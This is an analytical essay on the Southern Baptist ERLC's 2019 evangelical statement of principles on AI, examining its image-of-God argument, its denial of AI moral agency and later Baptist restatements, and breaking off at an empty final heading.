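# The ERLC's 2019 AI statement on the image of God, human dignity and moral agency

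## What the statement is and how it is written

"Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" is a declaration on theology and ethics that the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released in Washington, D.C., on 11 April 2019. The ERLC is the public policy body of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. ERLC staff and advisers wrote the text for evangelicals, meaning Protestants who treat the Bible as the final authority on belief and conduct. About seventy pastors, scholars and leaders of Christian organisations signed it.

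The statement's central theological claims are about what separates people from machines. The signers hold that only human beings bear the image of God, and that AI is a tool that cannot be a moral agent, meaning a being answerable for right and wrong. They also hold that no future AI will equal human worth or satisfy humanity's deepest longings. The rest of the statement applies these beliefs to particular uses of AI.

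### The ERLC and the release

The ERLC began in 1947 as the Christian Life Commission and took its present name in 1997, according to The Baptist Paper's *About the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission* (2025). Local churches send "messengers" to the Convention's annual meeting, and these messengers elect the trustees who govern the ERLC. Under a mandate the Convention approved in 1997, the ERLC helps churches apply biblical ethics and represents the Convention's ethical positions to the public and to officials. The Convention has no hierarchy, so nothing the ERLC publishes binds a local church. Messengers did not adopt their own resolution on AI until 2023. The 2019 statement has only the authority of the people who drafted and signed it.

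Russell Moore was president of the ERLC at the time. Jason Thacker, its creative director, led the project and wrote the five-page text with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon, reviewed the statement before publication and signed it. At the launch, Moore predicted "many, many good things" from AI and warned against the temptation to hand moral decisions to algorithms, according to Strode (2019), in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*. More than a decade earlier, as a professor of Christian ethics, he had asked students to consider whether a church might baptise a robot or a cyborg, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). The report is friendly, and it discloses that the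 magazine's editor in chief had signed the statement.

Sources differ slightly on the number of signers. Christianity Today reported about 65 on the day of release, and the ERLC gave the number as more than 60 in an explainer just after the launch. Strode reported nearly 70 at the end of April. By 2025 Baptist Press, the Convention's news service, was reporting more than 70, and The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) repeats that number. Late signatures would explain the rise, since Christianity Today counted only the initial endorsers.

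The ERLC and Southern Baptist outlets have also called the statement the first of its kind. Thacker, in the ERLC's *Nine months later*, called it the first set of guiding principles on AI from a Protestant Christian group. Baptist Press later broadened this to the first faith-based statement on AI ethics, which is wrong on any ordinary reading. On 5 February 2019, two months before the Washington launch, Mac Donald (2019) described a Catholic text in *COMECE reaffirms primacy of human person in response to robotisation*. That text, published by COMECE, the commission of Catholic bishops' conferences in the European Union, argues from human dignity for the primacy of the human person over robots. Thacker's narrower claim holds up better. On 1 February the Conference of European Churches (2019), a fellowship of 114 Orthodox, Protestant and Anglican churches, had sent the EU detailed comments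 on its draft AI guidelines, but the churches were responding to the EU's document and did not draw up their own principles.

### Affirmations and denials

The statement has a preamble and twelve articles. Each article has one passage on what the signers affirm, one on what they deny, and a list of Bible references. One reader, in the forum thread *The "Evangelical" Statement on AI*, counted 64 references in all.

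American evangelicals know this form from the Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy of 1978, which defends the doctrine that the Bible contains no errors. It has 19 articles of affirmation and denial, according to Christian Today's *What is the Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy*. Grace to You, the ministry of the preacher John MacArthur, likens the pairs to a "protective perimeter" around the doctrine. The comparison fits because each denial excludes a related view that someone could still hold after agreeing to the affirmation. An affirmation alone is often broad enough for people who disagree with one another to sign it in good conscience.

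In Article 3, for example, the signers first approve of AI as a means "to inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making", in the wording Christianity Today quotes. A hospital board that uses software to rank patients for transplants could accept that sentence and still blame the software when a family complains. The signers rule out this excuse by denying "that humans can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI. This means both that such a transfer is impossible and that attempting it would be wrong. Neither claim settles whether the board may let the software choose if the board takes the blame. One critic, the scientist Joshua Swamidass, raised this gap in the case of driverless cars.

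Articles 1, 2, 3 and 12 form the theological core and cover the image of God, AI as technology, the relationship of AI and humanity, and the future of AI. The other eight cover medicine, bias, sexuality, work, data and privacy, security, war and public policy. The boldest claims in the core articles are mostly in the denials, where the signers reject moral agency for technology and deny that AI will ever reach "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image-bearers".

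The statement's form makes those claims harder to assess, because affirmations and denials are conclusions. The Bible references indicate where the signers think the support lies, but the articles contain little argument connecting the passages to the conclusions. Readers have to find much of the reasoning in what Thacker and the ERLC wrote elsewhere. Thacker conceded part of this in *Nine months later*, where he wrote that most of the critical feedback concerned issues the drafters had not addressed directly because they wanted a concise document.

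### The terms behind the claims

The image of God, or *imago Dei*, is the teaching, drawn from Genesis 1:26-27, that God made human beings in his likeness. Theologians disagree about what this likeness is. The teaching is part of the Southern Baptist confession of faith, the Baptist Faith and Message. The ERLC quotes the confession's definition of man as "the special creation of God, made in His own image". The confession also says that every person of every race has full dignity. An image-bearer is a being made in God's image, which for the signers means a human being. Dignity is a being's inherent worth, regardless of its usefulness or achievements.

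A moral agent is a being, such as an adult human, that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for what it does. Engineers and ethicists sometimes use the term more loosely. The ERLC's explainer describes self-driving cars as a type of "artificial moral agent" because someone must program them to respond when a collision is unavoidable. The explainer leaves the choice of moral framework to humans, so this looser usage need not contradict Article 3, though it makes the meaning of the article's key term less clear.

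A being has moral status if its interests count morally for their own sake, whether or not it is a moral agent. A newborn baby has moral status even though it isn't responsible for its actions. Legal personhood, by contrast, is the capacity, granted by law, to hold rights and duties, and companies have it as well as humans. A legislature can grant it to a company without supposing that the company has feelings, and could in principle do the same for software.

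The statement does not always distinguish worth from moral agency. The denial in Article 1 opposes assigning technology "a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency", but a person who thinks an AI could have one of these properties need not think it could have the others. Someone might accept that a machine cannot be guilty of anything and still ask whether it could be wronged. Article 1 rejects both possibilities together, though the grounds for rejecting each may not be the same.

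Transhumanism is the view that technology can and should take humans beyond their biological limits, including ageing and death. It bears on Article 12, where the signers deny that AI will make people "more or less human". One supporter at Southern Evangelical Seminary welcomed the statement as a starting point but thought it was still an open question how far AI can enhance human intelligence before the result is more, or less, than a human being.

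### The view the ERLC set out to answer

An essay introducing the statement explains the ERLC's motive. It opens with Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to process drone video and identify potential targets. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's part in the programme, and Google dropped the contract and issued principles for its AI work. The ERLC thought those principles and Google's later trouble over an ethics board showed a lack of moral clarity. In its view, corporations, and increasingly governments, often put economic utility above the value of human beings.

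The ERLC holds that many developments in AI are associated with a materialist worldview, in which a human being is only a highly advanced organic computer. In this view, a person's worth is their economic usefulness, so people who contribute more are worth more. The ERLC regards this result as the antithesis of the gospel. It holds that God made each person in his image, and that human worth rests on the status and role God gave humanity in creation, not on anyone's abilities or output.

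The weak step in the argument is the one from materialism to valuing people by their economic use. A materialist can hold that people count because they can suffer, or because they can reason and choose, neither of which depends on earning power. The essay names no materialist who measures people by their output. The complaint about corporate practice does not need this step, because a firm can treat its workers as economic units whatever its managers believe about the soul.

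The ERLC's answer also bears on the worth of machines, which a protest against economic thinking alone would not need to address. If human worth rested on intelligence or productivity, a machine that outdid people at both would have some claim to equal or greater worth. No level of performance gives a machine that claim if worth comes from a status that God confers.

Timing was also a motive. The essay's author regretted that the church had reacted late on race, abortion and sexuality, and wanted it to enter the debate over AI before others had settled it. That helps explain why the signers made claims about every AI "that will ever be created" when the systems they knew were voice assistants and recommendation algorithms. Thacker later wrote that the drafters wanted a document more timeless than tied to one cultural moment, with categories ready for advanced systems that did not yet exist.

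### Whom the signers represent

Swamidass, an evangelical who uses machine learning in biological and medical research, found the document disappointing. In The Wall Street Journal (2019), a month after the release, he compared it with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, one of the most important statements of modern evangelicalism. By his account, 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted that covenant after an open drafting process. He wrote that the ERLC's signers were mostly conservative American Protestants, that the articles on just war and traditional marriage reflected this, and that almost none of the signers had expertise in AI. He would have preferred a list of questions to a far-reaching statement of convictions.

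Swamidass was largely right about who signed the statement. In the forum thread where he discussed his draft article, a reader counted 15 pastors, 29 people at universities, 18 leaders of Christian organisations and 7 people in media, and noticed no computer science researchers. This rough tally helped shape the article, so it doesn't independently confirm his claim, but the names in Strode's report are consistent with it. They include many signers from outside the Southern Baptist Convention, from groups such as Focus on the Family and the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, but almost none from outside the United States. Swamidass's claim that the text often reads as if nobody had consulted AI scientists or ethicists is weaker, because ethicists were among the signers and Parker had reviewed the draft statement.

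In Christianity Today, Michael Paulus, who taught information studies at Seattle Pacific University, wished the statement were "more diverse and inclusive, theologically as well as technologically". Paulus thought this would have allowed broader discussion of human nature and hope for the future, but still considered the text a constructive first step. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, praised the statement as pioneering but judged it stronger on theology than on practical problems.

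Thacker replied in the ERLC's nine-month assessment that the narrow theology was "by design", because the drafters were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals, much less for all Christians. They meant to add one perspective to a wider conversation. This fits the title, which describes the document as *an* evangelical statement. It fits the tone less well, since the signers tell Christians in general not to fear the future and describe the role of the church as a whole. His reply also does not address the complaint about technical expertise, since choosing a particular theology does not make a group better informed about machines.

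Even Southern Baptists disagree about the ERLC's standing. Some critics say it does not adequately represent the range of opinion in the Convention, and some have called for cuts to its funding, as The Baptist Paper reported in 2025. Those complaints concern its public positions in general. There is better evidence of agreement on the theology of AI, because the messengers' 2023 resolution includes the confession "that God alone has the power to create life", which the signers had put into Article 12 of the statement four years earlier.

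## The image of God as the ground of human dignity

The *Evangelical Statement of Principles* opens with an account of what a human being is. In Article 1, the signers affirm that God made every person in his image with "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency", which sets people apart from everything else he made. They deny that technology should be assigned a human level of worth, dignity, or moral agency, or used to "usurp or subvert" the dominion that God gave to humanity alone. Dominion is the authority to rule and care for the earth that God gives the first humans in Genesis 1:28.

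In The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve*, a columnist ridiculed the dominion clause, taking it to mean that God objects to AI managing natural resources, even where it could control pollution and greenhouse gases to everyone's benefit. This is a misreading, because the signers accept technology that helps people rule but object to technology that displaces human rule. In Article 2 they describe the right use of AI as obedience to God's command to steward creation. A water company that lets software run its pumps keeps its authority as long as people set the aims and can overrule the software. The signers don't explain how to tell when help becomes rule, though, so it is unclear how their position applies to a company whose staff approve every recommendation without understanding it.

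### The argument in steps

Article 1 ends with eight Bible passages. With the ERLC's introductory essay to fill the gaps between them and the conclusions, the argument runs as follows:

1. God made human beings in his image. *(Scripture alone)*
2. Every human being bears that image, and bears it equally. *(Scripture alone)*
3. Human worth and dignity come from bearing the image and from nothing else. *(Scripture alone)*
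4. God gave the image, and dominion over the earth, to human beings and to no other part of creation. *(Scripture alone)*
5. AI systems are things that people make, and they are not human beings. *(ordinary observation)*
6. So no AI system has human worth or dignity, or any right to dominion. *(follows from 3, 4 and 5)*
7. People should not treat a thing as having a worth or an authority that it lacks. *(a moral principle that needs no Scripture)*
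8. So people should not assign human worth to AI or let it take over human dominion. *(follows from 6 and 7)*

Moral agency is missing from these steps because the signers defend that denial separately, in Article 3.

The conclusions follow from the premises, but the biblical support for the premises is uneven. Genesis 1:26-27 says plainly that God made humans in his image. The link between the image and human worth is an inference, best supported by Genesis 9:6, which gives the image as the reason murder is so grave. Oddly, the statement never cites that verse, though the ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands*, includes it among its references.

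Some of the passages the drafters chose fit better than others. In Jeremiah 1:5, God tells the prophet that he knew him before forming him in the womb, which suits the idea that human worth comes before any ability. Colossians 3:10 and Ephesians 4:24 fit less well because they describe God renewing believers in his likeness, which suggests that people have this likeness to different degrees. A common answer is that sin damages people's moral resemblance to God, but everyone keeps the image itself.

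The premise that God gave the image to humans alone has the weakest support. Genesis 1 contrasts humans with the animals they will rule, without saying whether any other being bears the image. Christians have not always limited the image to humans, either. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, judged that angels bear it to a greater degree than people do, according to *When Time Is of the Essence* (2001), an essay on his doctrine. *Image and Artifact*, an evangelical statement of June 2026 from outside the Southern Baptist Convention, words the claim more carefully, saying that man alone "among the creatures of this world" bears the image.

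### Four readings of the image

The argument also depends on what the image is. Dorobantu (2022) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* that Genesis gives hardly any clue. The Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck, whom the Reformed teaching ministry Ligonier quotes, wrote that Christians at first located the image variously in the body, rationality, free will, dominion over the world, or moral qualities such as love and justice. Four readings matter most for AI.

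For many centuries theologians took the image to be a capacity, usually reason. In *The End Or Term Of The Production Of Man*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas cites Augustine's view that God made man in his image "by giving him an intellectual soul", which raises him above the beasts. Aquinas infers that things without intellect do not have the image. Dorobantu notes that this reading went largely unchallenged while human superiority over animals seemed obvious. Darwin made it harder to hold, because the abilities thought to set people apart turned out to have evolved naturally.

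Other theologians identify the image with the role of ruling creation on God's behalf. This is the dominion in Bavinck's list, and Genesis supports the reading, since God mentions dominion and the image together. Anne Foerst, a theologian and computer scientist whose work Dorobantu discusses, goes further and locates the image only in God's mandate to care for creation, not in anything about human nature.

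On the relational reading, people image God by living in relationship with him and with one another. According to an essay from Ligonier (2005), a person's health, dependency or usefulness makes no difference to their value, because God designed human beings to enjoy a personal relationship with him through Jesus Christ.

The remaining possibility is that the image is a status that God confers and no ability earns. The Southern Baptist Convention's confession, the *Baptist Faith and Message 2000* (2000), comes close to this view. It bases the "full dignity" of every person on two acts of God, the creation of man in his own image and Christ's death for man. Strode reported that Russell Moore added a related ground at the statement's launch, arguing that God's becoming human in Jesus should change how Christians see other people.

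The ERLC adopted the status reading by basing human worth on "the status and role that God gave humanity", while granting that humans have distinctive attributes "like high-level reason and even relational capacity". The phrase "status and role" combines two readings that can differ, because a role might be something a person has to perform. Later in the same essay, the writer says that "who you are is not tied to what you do", so the role must be an appointment that a person holds whether or not they can carry it out.

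### A newborn, a man with dementia and a capable AI

Who bears the image of God can depend on the reading chosen. The table covers a newborn girl, a man with advanced dementia who no longer recognises his children, and an AI system that reasons better than most professionals. It shows which of them would bear the image if the first three readings depended on present abilities.

| What the image is | Newborn | Man with dementia | Capable AI |
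|---|---|---|---|
| A capacity to reason | No | No longer | Possibly |
| A role of ruling creation | No | No longer | Possibly |
| A relationship with God and others | Barely | Less and less | Disputed |
| A status that God confers | Yes | Yes | No |

The capacity reading gives the ERLC the wrong answer in every case. It also makes healthy adults unequal, since some reason better than others. According to *When Time Is of the Essence*, the theologian Fulkerson similarly objects to fixed definitions of the image because they implicitly exclude some kinds of people from normal humanity. Aquinas avoids these problems by describing the image as a "natural aptitude" that lies in the nature of the mind and is found in all human beings. On this account, the girl and the man both have such a mind by nature, whatever they can do with it, and a machine with no intellectual soul lacks the image however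 well it reasons. But whether a being has the image then depends on whether it has an intellectual soul, which no test of performance can settle.

The role reading gives the same answers if the role is a job. Neither the girl nor the man governs anything, while an AI could manage a fishery. Foerst accepts that sufficiently intelligent robots could choose to perform the image of God as people do. Dorobantu reports that another theologian, Karen O'Donnell, argues that advanced AI might have a legitimate claim to the image understood in this way. The answers change if the role is an office. A baby who inherits a throne is king from the first day. The regent who governs for him is not king, however able, and the AI would be at most a regent.

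Relationships are harder to judge, because the girl cannot yet knowingly return her parents' love and the man is losing the ability to, while an AI can keep up an affectionate conversation for hours. Noreen Herzfeld, who like Foerst works in both theology and computer science, believes that AI will never be capable of an authentic relationship. Jordan Wales argues that being a person takes consciousness and an interior life, which AI built on the current pattern could never have. Dorobantu doubts that even a conscious AI would qualify, because it would experience the world so differently from any human. These replies exclude AI by appealing to an inner capacity, but the man's inner life is failing too. The Ligonier essayist avoids this difficulty by appealing to the relationship God designed people for, whether or not they can take part in it now.

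So the first three readings protect the girl and the man only when their defenders ask what God made a person to be instead of what that person can do. The status reading starts with that question. It holds that God has conferred the image on the girl and the man but not on the machine, regardless of their abilities.

Southern Baptists have reasons unrelated to AI for wanting this result. They oppose abortion and assisted suicide, and in both cases a test of capacity would count against the people they want to protect. At the Convention's June 2026 meeting, messengers affirmed that disability leaves a person's dignity "undiminished", as Roach (2026) reported in *Disability ministry, immigration, assisted suicide among issues addressed by SBC resolutions*. They also reaffirmed the sanctity of life from conception to natural death.

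A drawback of the status reading is that nothing observable about a being shows whether it has the status. Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, counted the resulting independence from technology in the statement's favour. He argued in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019) that the signers needed little expertise in AI because they were writing about the basic natures of humans and machines, which no technical advance can alter. Bartlett is right about Article 1 if the image is a status. He is less convincing when he adds that the signers merely restated traditional theology, since much of the tradition located the image in the intellect. On that view, it matters a good deal whether a machine could have an intellect.

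### What moral agency an infant has

A conferred status explains the newborn's worth but not her moral agency, which the signers put in the same list. On the natural reading of their sentence, "intrinsic and equal" describes all three nouns, so a day-old baby has as much moral agency as an adult. Yet a baby cannot act rightly or wrongly. The *Baptist Faith and Message*, the Southern Baptists' own confession, says people become transgressors "as soon as they are capable of moral action", which implies that they are not capable at first. The man with dementia raises the same difficulty, because his family no longer blames him for what he does.

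Reading "equal" as modifying only "worth" would not help much, because the signers would still be affirming that God created *each* human being, including the baby, with moral agency.

The most charitable reading treats moral agency as a part of human nature that people exercise more or less fully at different times. The girl belongs to a kind of creature that God made to know right from wrong and to answer to him, and she will grow into doing so unless something prevents her. Illness has stopped the man from exercising his agency but has not changed the kind of being he is. Both share this nature equally with a healthy adult, even though they are less able to act on it. The Southern Baptist Convention's confession gives this reading some support because it says God endowed "man", meaning humanity as a whole, with freedom of choice at the beginning. Aquinas reasoned similarly about the image.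 The Catholic Treasury Network summarizes his view as being that the image is in the soul because the soul turns to God or at least "has a nature that enables it to turn to God".

This reading makes the sentence defensible but brings a capacity back into the account, one that humans have by nature even when they cannot exercise it. A capable AI system can discuss a moral dilemma, which no newborn can do, so the signers must also show that a machine lacks the relevant nature, but Article 1 contains no account of natures.

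*Image and Artifact* holds that God gives each human soul directly and that no technical process can produce one. *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), which introduced the text, complained that evangelicals had produced little good theology about AI and had mostly left out doctrines such as the image of God and the nature of the soul. This criticism is unfair to the ERLC's 2019 statement on the image of God, which is the subject of its first article, but fair on the soul, which the statement never mentions.

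### How Southern Baptists have restated the doctrine

Southern Baptists have revisited Article 1 in at least four later texts. In all of them, human worth comes from God's act, and machines do not have that worth. The drafters have changed what they say about human capacities, and the most recent text is blunter about machines.

*On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, adopted by messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans in June 2023, states the status reading most clearly. It objects that society's false assumptions about being human are often "rooted merely in human capacities rather than in divinely granted ontological status", meaning a being's standing by virtue of what it is. It bases human value on bearing the image of God, not on "what we do or contribute to society". It also describes humans collectively as "distinct moral agents"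 and omits the words "each" and "equal", so the puzzle about infants does not arise.

By 2025 the ERLC had a new reason not to base human dignity on intelligence. RaShan Frost, its director of research, observes in the foreword to *The Work of Our Hands* that AI routinely performs tasks once considered defining aspects of human intelligence, including reasoning, decision-making and learning. A church that had based human worth on those abilities would now have to revise its teaching. The guide's framework bases human worth on "what God says about us", not on performance, perceived usefulness or "mere capacities". A separate principle on relationships states that God designed people for community, and the ERLC warns that AI imitates human qualities by, for example, referring to itself as "I". In this account, community is part of God's purpose for people but not the basis of their worth.

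Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) restores human capacities to the account of the image of God. Lifeway, the Convention's publishing arm, brought pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist entity to Tennessee in April 2026 to help write guidance for ministers, and published the result in June. Jason Thacker, who had led the 2019 project, was the principal drafter. The statement still grounds human value in God's love and in his setting people apart, whatever their "stage of development, location, or abilities", which covers both newborns and people with dementia. It adds that the image shows itself in many ways, including "our rational, relational, and representative capacities".

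That sentence includes all three of the older readings, with "representative" standing for the role of acting on God's behalf, but it treats them as signs of the image, not as its basis. A machine's reasoning would therefore not prove that it bears the image, just as a fever does not prove that someone has flu. A baby who shows none of these signs can still bear it. The drafters do not explain this distinction, and a reader who misses it could take a rational machine as evidence that machines can bear the image, which the drafters deny.

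The Alabama Baptist State Convention went furthest on machines. Its messengers met in Trussville on 17 and 18 November 2026 and adopted a resolution on AI, human dignity and stewardship without changes, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). They affirm that "no machine bears the image of God" (quoted in Yaffee, 2026, *‘No machine bears the image of God’*). They go beyond Article 1, whose signers said what people should not assign to technology, by stating that God gave each person a dignity, worth and moral responsibility "which no machine can possess or confer". The words "or confer" are a useful addition because they mean that a person's worth does not depend on an algorithm's rating of them. The messengers also define AI broadly enough to cover any such system "by whatever name it may be called", so a new label would not exempt a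 future machine.

However, the Alabama messengers wrote that God endowed "each person" with moral responsibility, which brought back the puzzle about infants that the 2023 wording had avoided. Their wording needs to be read as charitably as that of the 2019 signers.

### Readers who do not accept the premises

The columnist in The Humanist mocked the statement and rejected the whole basis of its argument. He pointed out that people wrote the Bible thousands of years before anyone imagined AI, and he thought most of the biblical references had little or nothing to do with the articles they followed. The underlying objection is sound, because someone who doubts that God exists, or that Genesis is a reliable guide to what God did, has no reason to accept the four premises that rest on Scripture alone, and the conclusions about AI do not follow without them.

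The usual reply is that the signers were writing for people who already accept those premises. They say in the preamble that they want "to equip the church", and a text for believers need not first prove that the Bible is true. The reply is a good one if the purpose is to help, for example, a pastor whose congregation asks whether a chatbot could have a soul, since the pastor needs to know what follows from their shared beliefs.

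Southern Baptists also want the doctrine of the image of God to inform public debate with people who do not share their faith. Thacker hoped to join a wider conversation, which the ERLC's nine-month assessment described as one "among people of all faiths and no faith at all". Brent Leatherwood, the ERLC's president in 2023, said that year's resolution would become the cornerstone of its advocacy on AI, according to McWhorter (2023), in *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI*. In the resolution, the messengers call on leaders in government and industry to uphold "the unique nature of humanity", but a senator who is not a Christian needs a reason other than the doctrine to agree.

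The claims about people are easy to justify on secular grounds. Many humanists believe that a newborn and a man with dementia matter as much as anyone else, and they can support laws that protect both without appealing to Genesis. The claim about machines is harder to justify in secular terms. Someone who thinks that a being matters because it can suffer will want to know whether an AI can suffer, and the doctrine of the image of God offers no way to find out.

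## Why AI is called a tool and not a moral agent

Even if AI lacks the image of God, it might still be a moral agent, because a being does not need human worth to do wrong. The signers address this in Article 3. They approve of using AI to inform moral decisions because it is a tool that processes data well and "often mimics or exceeds human ability", but they affirm that technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility". They also reject ceding human accountability to any AI "that will ever be created", and add that God will judge only humanity, both for its own actions and for those of its tools.

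The concession about ability keeps the argument from depending on how intelligent machines are. Jason Thacker wrote in the ERLC's nine-month assessment that people were already creating tools that could "outperform us mentally in some ways". Even a machine that beat every doctor at diagnosis would not be evidence against Article 3. But the signers then need another ground for denying it moral agency, one that no later invention could remove.

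### Three claims in one article

Article 3 makes three claims: AI cannot be responsible for anything, humans are always responsible for what AI does, and humans should not hand over their responsibility. A person could accept any one of these without the others. A man who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer is also a moral agent, so a company could be to blame for what its AI did even if the AI shared the blame. The signers could therefore have rejected the excuse that "the computer did it" without claiming that no machine will ever be a moral agent.

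The signers assert that AI cannot be responsible but give no reason, and calling it a tool does not supply one. If a tool is just something people make and use, it might also be an agent. If a tool by definition cannot be an agent, the signers still have to show that every future AI will be a tool in that sense.

The signers base their argument for human responsibility on God's judgment. In Romans 2:6-8, the first passage they list, Paul warns that God will repay each person according to what they have done. The other three passages concern sins, virtues and forgiveness. All four support the belief that people answer for their own conduct, but none is about the things people make. Deuteronomy 22:8 would have been a better choice, because it requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that the builder does not bear the guilt if someone falls off.

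The ban on handing responsibility over to AI makes more sense as a warning against acting as if this were possible, since there seems little point in forbidding something nobody can do. A doctor who believes the software will take the blame for a diagnosis has less reason to check it. This warning is probably the most useful advice in the article, and it would be sound even if machines could share the blame.

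### How a tool can fail to be neutral

In Article 2, the signers treat AI as a product of human creativity that people can use for good, yet they "deny that the use of AI is morally neutral". A reader objected in a forum thread, *Southern Baptist Statement of Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, that Alfred Nobel meant dynamite to save labour in cutting tunnels and terrorists use it to maim, so it is neutral until someone applies it to a good or bad end. The example fits the signers' wording better than the reader thought, because the denial concerns the *use* of AI, and anyone who uses dynamite uses it for some purpose.

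Later Southern Baptist texts make the stronger claim that the tool itself is not neutral. In its 2025 guide for churches, the ERLC argues that tools "mediate the values of the larger culture" and press people towards efficiency and convenience. It warns pastors who use AI to prepare sermons that the training of these systems favours some interpretations and traditions over others, possibly against Baptist convictions. A well-meaning pastor could pick up that slant without noticing. Lifeway's Brentwood Statement also says that tools "reflect and push the values of their creators and our larger culture". The dynamite objection does apply to these texts, since it denies that a tool has any moral character before someone uses it.

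The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, shows how a tool can have a moral character without being an agent. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldier who laid it meant to kill that child, and the mine has no mind. But people designed it to explode under pressure and put it where someone might step on it, which makes it different from a falling rock. Johnson calls such objects "far from neutral" because their makers' purposes still shape how they behave, and the makers and users remain part of whatever the objects do.

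Articles 2 and 3 are compatible because an AI system can favour efficiency by its developers' design without being guilty of anything, just as a landmine is dangerous by design but not guilty.

The Brentwood drafters add that AI tools "are not moral subjects" when explaining why AI cannot replace missionaries. They don't define the phrase, but they then deny that these tools can experience God's saving message. That goes further than Article 3, where the signers deny only that AI can act morally.

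### The driverless car

Suppose a self-driving car is carrying a woman and her son when a man steps off the kerb. The car can brake in its lane and probably hit him, or swerve towards a wall and endanger its passengers, and nobody on board has time to choose. Joshua Swamidass raised a dilemma of this kind in The Wall Street Journal. The statement's signers seemed to him to oppose letting AI make such decisions, though he found the text unclear, and he feared that it could encourage needless bans on life-saving technology.

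Jonathan Bartlett replied in Mind Matters that Swamidass had misunderstood the article. He argued that people who build a driverless car are not ceding moral accountability to it but "merely making the decisions ahead of time", and that they remain responsible if those decisions turn out to be wrong. He applied this even to programmers who let huge quantities of data determine what the car does.

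Bartlett is right that the article does not prohibit driverless cars. The signers forbid people to cede accountability, which is different from delegating a task. Where they wanted a human involved in a particular kind of decision, they said so. Article 10 requires "human oversight or review" of lethal military action that AI carries out or substantially enables, but the signers set no such condition for moral decisions in general. In its essay introducing the statement, the ERLC even listed cars among the things that AI would soon control, and did not object.

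Still, Swamidass had some reason to find the text unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which can mean blame for what has happened, from forward-looking responsibility, a duty to do something in future. Bartlett took the article to be about blame. But a driver also has a duty to watch the road, and the signers deny that people should cede their "responsibilities", in the plural. If those include the driver's duty, the woman must not sleep while the car drives. The article does not make clear which meaning the signers intended.

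Bartlett's reply works best if the engineers wrote a rule, such as one that makes the car brake and never leave its lane. In that case, they decided months in advance what would happen to the man, and they must answer for it if the rule was bad.

Now suppose the car learned to drive from recordings of millions of journeys. It swerves, the boy dies, and the engineers are as surprised as anyone. They decided which recordings to use, how to test the car and how many failures to accept before selling it, and they are responsible for those decisions. But nobody decided that the car should risk the boy's life to spare the man's. Bartlett can hold the engineers responsible for releasing the car, but it is a stretch to say they chose the swerve.

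He also doesn't say who should answer for the boy's death. He insists that "one or more humans" stand at the end of every moral decision, but concedes that current trends in AI often leave the chain of responsibility ambiguous, especially for consumers. Those responsible could include the engineers, the company's directors, the officials who approved the car and the mother who bought it. The forum reader who raised the dynamite objection suspected Bartlett of confusing moral responsibility with legal culpability. The difference matters here because a court could make the company pay for the boy's death without finding that anyone had done wrong. The signers are concerned with guilt before God, which a company cannot settle by paying damages.

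### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that sometimes no human is responsible. He starts from the principle that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control, and he takes control to require knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operator is usually responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. But if a NASA technician is steering a rover on Mars with a signal that takes twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, Matthias thinks nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

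He then imagines a rover that learns to choose its own route from stored images of the ground it has crossed and records of how difficult each stretch was. If it falls into a hole, the technician can point out that no one commanded it to go there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover gained its experience on Mars, after the programmer had finished the work.

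Matthias finds the same difficulty with a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Having a specialist check every diagnosis would solve the problem, but the program exists because there is no specialist. He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly, a situation known as the responsibility gap.

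Matthias's argument counts against the claim that humans are always responsible for what AI does. The signers put that claim most strongly in Article 10, where they hold that human agents bear "full moral responsibility for any actions taken by the system" in war. His argument is compatible with their claim that AI cannot be responsible, since he doesn't blame the rover.

The Bible gives the statement's signers a reason to be more cautious about holding people responsible for what AI does. Under Exodus 21:28-29, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death is not liable unless the ox had gored before and the owner ignored a warning. An ox, though not a machine, is property that acts without its owner's command, and the owner's guilt depends on what he knew. People who take the Bible as their final authority could reasonably apply the same limit on liability to a machine that learns.

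Johnson takes a stricter view. She describes a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. In her view their ignorance "makes no difference", because releasing something they don't fully understand is itself risky behaviour. Her argument is convincing for a program meant to do harm, but less so for the cancer program, whose designers took care and whose patients might otherwise get no diagnosis. Taking a risk is sometimes right. The designers are then responsible for having taken it, but they have not done wrong if a patient gets a false alarm.

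Southern Baptists have since adopted more defensible wording for such cases. In the 2023 resolution, the messengers hold people responsible for the "development and use" of AI, and the Brentwood drafters refer to how people "develop and employ" it. Under this wording, the designers of the cancer program are responsible for the care they took in making it and for the decision to release it, but not guilty of every mistake it makes. Neither text presents this as a correction of the 2019 statement.

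### Agency without a mind

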